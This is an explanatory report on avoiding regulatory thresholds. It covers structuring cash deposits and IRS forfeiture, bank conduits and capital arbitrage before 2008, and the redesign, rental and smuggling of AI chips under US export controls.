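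Filers sent in 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. These reports lead to far more investigations than cash reports do. FinCEN's figures show that 11.7% of the criminal investigations the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious-activity report and 9.2% with a cash report. Filers send in more than four cash reports for each suspicious-activity report, so a single suspicious-activity report is roughly forty times as likely to start an IRS case. Cash reports seem to matter more once a case is open, since the main subject in two-thirds of the new investigations appeared in at least one cash report.

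### Seizing money on the strength of a pattern

Once splitting deposits was itself a crime, a pattern of deposits could be enough for the government to take someone's money. Civil forfeiture lets the government take property connected with an offence without convicting the owner, and it never required proof of willfulness, even before 1994. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined how IRS criminal investigators had used this power. The auditors took a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for seizure. They could trace the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of these, or 91%, they found no sign that it came from crime or had served any crime except the alleged structuring. Investigators established tax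 violations in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 each.

Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations. The warrants relied mainly on bank records. Of 235 sets of documents the auditors read, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. A restaurant that takes in $9,200 in cash a day and deposits it every evening would match both descriptions. In 29% of the sets, the customer had also made transactions above $10,000, which is unexpected from someone trying to avoid reports.

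Investigators usually spoke to the owner only after seizing the money. They argued that an owner who heard of an investigation could move the funds, but as a result, judges signed the warrants without hearing the owner's side. In 54 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could handle at once. In 43 of those 54, the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered the explanation.

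In 141 of the 229 interviews (62%), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately staying below the threshold. That is structuring under the law as Congress rewrote it, so the 91% figure does not mean that 91% of these people were innocent. The IRS objected that the audit distinguished between legal and illegal money, which the statute does not do. The other 88 interviews are harder to defend, because they did not establish both knowledge and intent, and the government had usually taken the money by then.

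Some prosecutors' offices favoured "quick hit" seizures followed by a negotiated settlement, and state and local agencies had a financial incentive to take part because they could receive up to 80% of the proceeds. Of the 252 owners with lawful money, only one took her case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

The IRS had already said in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year. In 2016 the agency wrote to tell about 1,860 past owners that they could ask for their money back. Days after the audit came out, members of both parties reintroduced a bill to limit these seizures, as Money Laundering News (2017) reported. Congress adopted the bill's limits in the Taxpayer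 First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. An owner can also get a court hearing within 30 days of asking for one. These limits bind only the IRS, and structuring lawful money is still a crime.

### Pressure to raise the line

In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies said in guidance that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file a suspicious-activity report. The bank must also have some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report.

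The $10,000 threshold was still in force in August 2026 and has never been adjusted for inflation. PolicyRisk estimates that $10,000 in 1970 was worth about $80,000 in 2025 dollars. A House bill, the Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, would raise the threshold to $30,000. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it would also raise the suspicious-activity thresholds to $10,000 and $3,000. A House committee passed the bill by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to the community bankers' association (ICBA 2026). The bill's sponsor, Rep. Loudermilk, predicts that it would cut compliance work at banks and credit unions by 60 to 80% (*Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*). In July, FinCEN's director said that the Treasury might raise the thresholds itself (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both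 parties*).

IRS data give a reason not to raise the reporting threshold to $30,000. Nearly half of the investigations the agency's investigators opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000, Accounting Today reports, and the median amounts in the cash reports they used were between $12,000 and $12,543. A $30,000 threshold would have eliminated many of those reports. Investigators may not have needed them, since a person already under suspicion for other reasons may also have a cash report on file. A higher threshold would spare many ordinary businesses, but it would make splitting easier for anyone with a large sum. Someone with $90,000 would need three deposits instead of nine, and a pattern of three is much harder to detect.

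Along the southwest border, the Treasury has lowered the threshold instead. From September 2025 it required money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, in listed areas to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. An earlier order had set the threshold just above $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. A follow-up order kept it at $1,000 until September 2, 2026. A lower threshold in a few places gives people a reason to take their cash elsewhere, so some of them move it instead of splitting it.

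### Whose deposits, and for what purpose

An aggregation rule needs a stable identity to attach the pieces to, whether they are cash deposits or parts of a split AI system. Banks can use the account holder, whom they must identify, and the words "on behalf of" extend the total to cash that people carry for someone else. But the bank has to know about the connection. A few weeks after his tour of the banks, Ratzlaf gave three other people cash to buy more checks, and a teller looking at any one of them would have had little reason to think of him. Companies raise the same problem, since one person can own several. In November 2026 the Treasury proposed making permanent an exemption from rechecking a company's owners each time it opens an account, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*. The exemption saves work, but a bank that relies on an old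 check may not notice that two of its customers now have the same owner.

Because the offence depends on purpose, it can cover deposits split across days, banks and helpers, but it requires evidence of what a particular person intended. Bunching just below the threshold cannot provide that evidence, because it does not show which deposits were kept small to avoid a report, and a seizure warrant has to name someone. People's reactions on learning of the rule are better evidence. In 40% of the document sets that TIGTA read, investigators had interviewed bank employees, who might remember a customer taking back some of the cash on hearing that the bank would file a report. The Ratzlafs' cancelled purchases were similar evidence.

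## Off-balance-sheet conduits before 2008: moving bank assets to where less capital was required

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks set up companies to hold assets off their own balance sheets and promised to repay those companies' debts. Regulators could connect the companies to the banks because of these promises, but the assets still needed far less capital than they would have on the banks' own books. The saving depended on the legal form of the promise, which made little difference to who would bear a loss.

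Under Basel I, the 1988 international standard that US banks still followed in 2007, a bank needed capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. An ordinary business loan counted at 100% of its value, so $100 of such loans required $8 of capital. Securities with the top credit rating, AAA, counted at 20% in the United States, so $100 of them required $1.60. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so a bank can raise its profit by carrying the same risk with less capital, a form of regulatory arbitrage called capital arbitrage.

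### How a conduit saved capital

An asset-backed commercial paper conduit was a separate legal entity that bought assets such as mortgages, unpaid invoices and bonds. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how these conduits worked. The assets typically took three to five years to pay off, but the conduit funded them mainly with commercial paper, short-term debt that fell due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The buyers were mostly money market funds, which may hold only highly rated debt. The paper qualified because the sponsoring bank guaranteed it.

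Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid the paper whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank held the assets itself. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank repaid the paper only if the assets were not in default. Regulators treated this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash, and before 2004 they required no capital for it if the guarantee lasted a year or less. But the contracts defined default by measures that changed slowly, such as a rating downgrade or a rise in late payments, and half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. Investors who expected losses could stop buying new paper and have the bank repay what they held before the assets officially defaulted.

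Four US agencies revised the weights in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), a rule published in the Federal Register. The rule counted a short-term liquidity guarantee at 10% of the amount it covered, so a bank guaranteeing $100 of ordinary loans needed $0.80 of capital ($100 × 10% × 8%).

| How the bank supports $100 of assets | Capital for ordinary loans | Capital for AAA securities |
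|---|---|---|
| Holds them on its balance sheet | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| Credit guarantee to a conduit | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| Liquidity guarantee, over one year | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| Liquidity guarantee, up to one year, before the 2004 rule | $0 | $0 |
| Liquidity guarantee, up to one year, after the 2004 rule | $0.80 | $0.16 |

Many banks had to hold more than $0.80, because they also guaranteed 5 to 10% of a conduit's assets against credit losses. With a 10% guarantee, the bank held $0.80 against the first $10 and $0.72 against the other $90. The total of $1.52 was still 81% less than it would have held with the assets on its balance sheet.

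The rule also stopped liquidity guarantees from funding assets 90 days or more past due. The agencies had proposed 60 days but relaxed the limit after five commenters objected. Under either limit, investors whose paper matured within a month had plenty of time to be repaid before overdue assets lost liquidity support.

### Counting the conduits, then exempting them

Accounting has its own aggregation rule, consolidation, which requires a parent company to add the assets of entities it controls to its own. The energy company Enron had used vehicles like conduits to hide its debts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, reviewed such vehicles. Its new rule, issued in January 2003 and revised that December, required whoever held most of a vehicle's risks or rewards to consolidate it. For many conduits, that was the sponsoring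 bank. If the capital rules had followed the accounting rules, $100 of ordinary loans in such a conduit would have required the full $8 of capital.

Bank regulators prevented this with a 2004 rule that let banks permanently leave consolidated conduit assets out of their risk-weighted assets, on the ground that sponsors generally faced limited risk. In the same Federal Register notice, the agencies acknowledged that a liquidity guarantee exposes a bank to credit risk, since the bank may have to buy assets at the first sign of deterioration. They had proposed a 20% weight for short-term guarantees. Seven of the 13 comment letters objected that this was too high, mainly because past losses were low, and the agencies settled on 10%. Past losses were a poor guide to the risk because, as Acharya and colleagues point out, these assets default only in a severe downturn.

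US banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, and the agencies refused a request to exclude consolidated conduits from it. But large banks had already begun in 2003 to sell outside investors a note that absorbed a conduit's expected loss, which meant the bank did not have to consolidate the conduit. Because defaults had been rare, these notes amounted to only about 0.1% of conduit assets, and the bank kept nearly all the risk of a severe loss. After Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper, less than $1 billion of conduit assets remained on its balance sheet.

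### Evidence that capital rules drove the growth

Acharya and colleagues collected Moody's reports on all 938 conduits it rated between 2001 and 2009. Conduit paper stopped growing in late 2001, when FASB began its review, and started growing again in late 2004. Paper covered by commercial banks' liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. The 2004 rule had raised the capital charge on these guarantees from nothing to 10% of the full charge, so growth probably resumed because banks no longer faced the threat of a full charge. Mortgage lending was also booming in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence. But mortgage originators and specialist finance companies, which faced looser capital rules than banks, did not increase their use of liquidity guarantees.

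Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. These are only two countries, and some other feature of their banking systems could be the reason, but the result is what one would expect if banks used conduits to lower their capital requirements.

Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large US and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets had more liquidity-guaranteed conduit paper. When a bank's equity ratio was 2.6 percentage points higher, its conduit paper was lower by about 10% of its equity. This is a large difference, since conduit paper averaged 25% of equity. The official risk-weighted capital ratio had no significant link to the amount of conduit paper. Acharya and colleagues had expected a weak link, because banks used conduits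 to keep that ratio up. This is plausible, but it means that a weak link could hardly have counted against their explanation.

### Other reasons to set up a conduit

The difference in capital requirements is the most obvious reason conduits used liquidity guarantees more than credit guarantees. In January 2007 liquidity guarantees covered 61% of conduit paper and credit guarantees only 13%. Investors treated the two kinds of paper much alike when funding dried up later that year, so either guarantee should have satisfied them. Money market funds wanted safe short-term investments, and banks were well placed to guarantee them because deposits tend to flow into banks when markets are under stress. This could explain why conduits existed and why banks ran most of them, but not the choice of guarantee.

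Banks short of equity might also have had more assets they wanted to fund, whatever the capital rules. To test this, Acharya and colleagues repeated their comparison for conduits with credit guarantees, which saved no capital, and found no significant link with bank equity. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a link. Credit-guaranteed paper averaged only 1.8% of bank equity, and their main estimate implies that the same 2.6-point rise in the equity ratio would lower that paper by about 2.4% of equity.

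Conduits also attracted banks because they could borrow at close to the lowest rates in the market. But Acharya and colleagues estimate, from figures that two banks published, that sponsors earned only about 10 cents a year per $100 of conduit assets. Holding $8 of capital against those assets would have cost about 40 cents more than borrowing the same money, turning the profit into a loss of 30 cents. They conclude that banks would probably not have set up conduits if the capital requirement had been the same as for assets on the balance sheet. That calculation assumes a 100% risk weight. For AAA securities at the US weight of 20%, the extra cost would have been 8 cents, leaving a profit of 2 cents, so banks might still have set up some conduits under the same requirement.

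Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for conduits in a discussion paper, but "an important motive" in the published version. The later wording fits the evidence better. Their tests make it hard to explain the form and growth of conduits without referring to capital rules, but the tests don't measure how much conduit lending there would have been without those rules.

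### What happened when the funding stopped

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the main US overnight rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many investors stopped renewing their paper, and the amount of conduit paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The outstanding paper of conduits with weaker guarantees fell by roughly half relative to that of conduits with liquidity guarantees.

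No investor with a liquidity guarantee lost money. Across all types of guarantee, only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. The sponsors bore almost all the losses. Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost about $2 billion to $5 billion. These estimates are rough because they assume that the assets lost 5 to 15% of their value, but the repayment record doesn't depend on that assumption.

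Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had guaranteed $12.5 billion of paper while holding $1.3 billion of capital. It needed a bailout eight days after the BNP Paribas announcement. A full 8% capital requirement on the guaranteed paper would have meant holding another $1 billion, which still might not have covered its losses.

US rule-makers then closed both routes. In June 2009 FASB replaced the test based on expected losses with one based on who directs a vehicle's main activities and stands to bear significant losses or receive significant benefits, so selling a small note no longer moved a conduit off the balance sheet. In January 2010 the bank regulators stopped letting banks exclude consolidated conduits from risk-weighted assets, with a phase-in period. In Europe, the Basel II standard was already replacing the zero weight on short-term liquidity guarantees with a 20% weight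 when the crisis began.

### Lending outside banks in 2025 and 2026

Since the crisis, much of the riskier lending to businesses has moved to private credit funds, which raise money from investors such as pension funds and lend it directly to companies. US private credit vehicles held about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025, up from roughly $240 billion in 2012, according to Federal Reserve research (reported in EconoTimes, *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says*, 2026). Worldwide, non-bank finance held $256.8 trillion in 2024, or 51% of all financial assets, but that figure includes pension funds and insurers. The FSB (2025), an international body that monitors financial stability, counts $76.3 trillion in entities whose lending could create bank-like risks. It also warns that regulatory data on private credit are severely limited.

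Fritzdixon and Lu (2026), in *Bank Lending to Nondepository Financial Institutions*, report that US bank loans to non-bank financial firms rose from $56 billion in early 2010 to $1.32 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or 10% of all bank loans. The borrowers include mortgage lenders, insurers and private credit funds. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) put the total at $1.4 trillion at the end of 2025, up 35.2% in a year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Some of that increase came from banks reclassifying existing loans after new reporting instructions.

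*Private Credit Markets Theory, Evidence, and Emerging Frontiers* (2026), a survey of the research, examines whether this growth is an efficient reallocation of lending or regulatory arbitrage that moves risk to unregulated balance sheets. It cites a 2022 study by Chernenko and colleagues that attributes two-thirds of non-bank lending to constraints on banks. In 2013, for example, US regulators issued guidance to tighten standards for lending to heavily indebted companies. Fritzdixon and Lu note that these companies became even more likely to borrow from non-banks afterwards. They also describe causes unrelated to avoidance, including investors seeking higher returns when interest rates were low and borrowers wanting faster, more certain loans.

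Investors in private credit funds can absorb far more of the losses than investors in conduits could. *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability*, by Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, finds that equity typically makes up 65 to 80% of a fund's assets, compared with about 10% at US banks. Suppose a fund holds $100 of loans, financed with $70 from its investors and $30 from a bank. At a 100% risk weight, the bank needs $2.40 of capital instead of the $8 it would need if it made all the loans itself, but the fund's investors lose their $70 before the bank loses anything. A conduit's sponsor saved more capital than this while keeping nearly all the risk. On this evidence, most private credit funds do transfer risk away from banks, even where bank rules caused the lending to move.

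The transfer is incomplete, however. In a 2024 post that PYMNTS quotes, the Fed argued that banks had swapped direct exposure to loans for exposure to the non-banks that now hold them. Banks had also promised non-bank firms another $987 billion in undrawn credit as of the third quarter of 2025, according to Fritzdixon and Lu. In a crisis, many borrowers could draw on this credit at once, much as conduits called on their guarantees in 2007. So far only 0.15% of the loans are past due or no longer accruing interest, but some of the newer lenders have not been through a full credit cycle.

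Regulators are now easing some of the rules that may have pushed lending out of banks. In December 2025, the FDIC and another bank regulator withdrew the 2013 guidance, which should bring some of the lending back if the guidance was a major cause of the shift. Regulators have also proposed lower minimum risk weights for some securitizations (securities backed by pools of loans), which could make financing private credit funds more attractive to banks, according to experts cited in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, banks' own business loans and their loans to non-bank financial firms were the two categories that grew most in dollars, according to the FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026).

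## US export limits on AI chips: chips redesigned below the line, then rented abroad

Banks saved capital on conduits because regulators judged a guarantee by its legal wording. US export controls on AI chips instead rest on physical measurements, such as operations per second. Anyone can check these figures against a chip's data sheet, but the company that designs the chip chooses them. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips, repeatedly redesigned its products to stay below the limits. Chinese companies also used restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries.

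The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. A company needs a licence from BIS to ship a listed chip to certain countries, and BIS has usually refused licences to ship the most advanced chips to China. A chip just over the line could therefore lose its whole Chinese market, which makes this a very steep notch.

### The 2022 test and the A800

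The controls of October 2022 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. One was a score of at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the result is the same (624 × 8). Multiplying by bit length therefore keeps a designer from lowering the score by quoting the speed at a different bit length.

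The other condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, which the A100 just met. The condition made technical sense because companies train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. But the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so reducing either figure was enough to exempt a chip. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data rate cut to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the same TPP and a data rate of 400 GB/s instead of 900.

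The buyer's loss in speed depended on how much time the chips spent exchanging data. Suppose the exchange takes 20% of a job's time on unmodified chips (an invented share). On the A800 the exchange takes 1.5 times as long, so a 100-hour job takes 110 hours. On the H800 it takes 2.25 times as long, so the same job takes 125 hours. A buyer can largely make up for delays of that size by adding chips.

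CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these chips as legally developed and reports BIS's view that they could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia had complied with the text of the rule while keeping most of the capability it was meant to restrict, which is avoidance rather than adjustment or smuggling.

### October 2023: counting power per square millimetre

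A year later BIS dropped the data-rate condition, so a chip with a slower link was no longer exempt. CSET infers that officials also wanted to lower the TPP line from 4,800 to 1,600, because Chinese companies could train large models by using more of the weaker chips. A line at 1,600 alone would have covered old data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips that officials did not want to restrict.

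In response, the 2023 rule added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Newer manufacturing fits more computing into the same area, so density indicates how advanced a chip is. The rule requires a full licence for a data-centre chip if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04, just over the density threshold.

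A density limit helps prevent splitting because dividing a chip doesn't change its density. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 on 814 square millimetres, a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten pieces, with a TPP of 1,583 each, to get below 1,600. Even then, it could not put the ten back together on one circuit board, because an aggregation rule in place since 2022 counts all the chips on a board together before applying the test.

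| Chip | TPP | Data rate between chips | Performance density | 2022 rule, for China | 2023 rule, for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

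BIS also created a notification class just below the full-licence range. Companies must apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipping these chips to China. For data-centre chips, the class covers a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and also a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92. It covers gaming chips only if their TPP is at least 4,800. Nvidia's top gaming chip of the time, the RTX 4090, exceeded that threshold. Within about two months, Nvidia had a Chinese version, the 4090D, with 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP just under 4,800.

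The lighter treatment of gaming chips adds a test of purpose to rules otherwise based on measurement. A chip belongs in the stricter class if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres, which officials and lawyers judge from its features and publicity, according to CSET. The maker controls both, but the features are harder to change because a data centre needs fast connections that a gamer does not.

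Self-classification is a bigger weakness where a Chinese company designs the chip and a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC makes it. CSET noted in 2023 that foundries could not screen incoming designs for TPP and density, and relied mainly on what customers told them. Under the 2023 rule, foundries were to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one in an AI processor from Huawei, which is under US sanctions. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

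### The H20, just under every line

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, uses the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, with most of the computing power switched off. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. The density calculation counts the whole logic area, including circuits that are switched off, so switching them off lowers both TPP and density. The H20's density is 2.9. A chip of that density enters the notification class at a TPP of 2,400, so the H20, 1.3% below that threshold, did not require notification.

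This redesign gave up much more computing power than the A800 had. The H20 has 15% of the H100's, so it takes almost seven H20s to match one H100 in TPP. For training, then, the redesign was closer to a lawful adjustment that left less reason for the check. But the 2023 tests did not measure memory, and Nvidia improved it. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can answer users with a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again for each piece of text it produces.

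In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed an export licence, without changing the general rule. This is a quick way to restrict a single product, but it leaves other chipmakers less sure which chips need a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and supplies it could no longer use. That July the administration said it would grant the licences after all.

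### The January 2026 rule: a higher ceiling with conditions

The US then began to consider exports of chips much more powerful than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The notice names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times the H20's. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products.

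BIS learned from the earlier rounds and set a bandwidth ceiling, which closes the gap that Nvidia had exploited with the H20. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared on January 15, 2026, so a company cannot design a new chip to fit just under the 21,000 limit. Applicants must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

The rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If a company has sold 400,000 units of a chip at home, it can send up to 200,000 to China. A maker with two qualifying chips has two allowances. Each allowance rises with US sales, because the cap restricts China's share of supply rather than the computing power it receives.

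An independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country, though it may test a sample from each batch. The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are there. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

The easier review covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. On paper, such a company can now get the chips more easily in China than abroad.

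### Country tiers that BIS never enforced

A year earlier, in the last days of the Biden administration, the government had tried to sort the whole world into tiers. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exemptions for some destinations and buyers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier was countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, and most countries were in between.

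Each country in the middle tier would have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre companies would have faced looser limits. A company headquartered in the top tier could seek "universal" status, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that this status would let the company build data centres without further permission anywhere except in embargoed countries. Companies from the middle tier could get only "national" status, which covered specified locations.

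A small-order exception would have let each buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. These orders would not have counted toward the country quota, so thirty separate buyers in one country could have received 51,000 chips in a year, more than the country's quota for the period. Adding up orders by buyer works only if the exporter can tell which buyers are connected.

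The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that for certain shipments within the top tier, the rule also required the buyer to promise not to pass the chips' computing power outside that tier, including by renting out access. Above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first shipment.

Nobody knows how buyers would have responded to these tiers, because BIS announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The 2025 announcement also left companies unsure for a year whether an older restriction on Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did.

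### Buying abroad, renting abroad and smuggling

That older restriction dates from November 2023, when the new chip tests took effect. Until then, a Chinese company could have its subsidiary in another country buy restricted chips. BIS closed this route by requiring a licence for these chips anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. CSET notes that BIS had never before used a customer's headquarters to prevent circumvention.

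The 2023 rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When an engineer in Beijing sends data to a chip in Malaysia and receives the results, no chip crosses a border. CSET pointed out this gap in its account of the 2023 rule and predicted that officials would take it up within a year.

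Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to set up data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology groups, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

Smuggling, by contrast, has been a crime since the limits began. Smugglers move the chips themselves into China without a licence, usually with false papers. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that year that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would equal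 about 940,000 H20s in TPP.

| Route | Where the chip runs | Legal position | Main US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign below the line | China | Lawful | New tests, October 2023 |
| Purchase by a subsidiary abroad | Third country | Needs a licence since November 2023 | Headquarters test |
| Rental from another owner | Third country | Long treated as lawful | Licence above a set volume, November 2026 |
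| Smuggling | China | Crime | Prosecutions, licences for more countries |

Politicians often conflate the last two routes. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading US models on benchmarks. A White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using it remotely through a party in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* that only the first would have been an offence. BIS's enforcement staff began drawing up separate lists, one of countries with black markets in chips and another of countries where Chinese firms rented them. A single company may be involved in both activities, since US officials also suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on.

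### The November 2026 rule: a licence to serve Chinese customers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS will decide these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

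It takes 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, to reach the line of 12,000,000. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 are enough. A fixed line covers more data centres as chips improve, much as fixed dollar thresholds cover more banks as prices rise.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which had a combined TPP of 32.4 million, almost three times the new threshold. TPP measures speed, whereas training-compute thresholds for AI models count total computation. A customer can therefore stay below the TPP threshold and still do a fair amount of training by taking longer. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 H800s could supply in five months while staying below the threshold. However, five months is a long wait in this industry, and the strongest models now take far more computing than V3 did.

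Attaching the duty to the chip helps BIS because its legal powers concern the movement of goods. Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud contracts, and a bill to give it that authority had passed only the House. The new rule still regulates exports and transfers of chips, but it makes permission depend on who will use them. It also treats a later change of use as a transfer, so a data centre in Japan that buys chips for Japanese customers needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

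Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS's May guidance was more relaxed, telling bona fide operators that they need not stop what they were already doing (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster thinks some of the new rule's claims about the legality of past rentals could be challenged. "Lawful rental" therefore describes how companies and their lawyers understood the law, and BIS may yet dispute that understanding in particular cases.

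A separate part of the rule targets diversion, including smuggling. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers meet a reporting requirement, which is monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*. Because traders could reroute chips through other countries, BIS has let the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list and has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. A rental business can't avoid the 12 million line by relocating, because the line applies everywhere.

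### Splitting customers or sites

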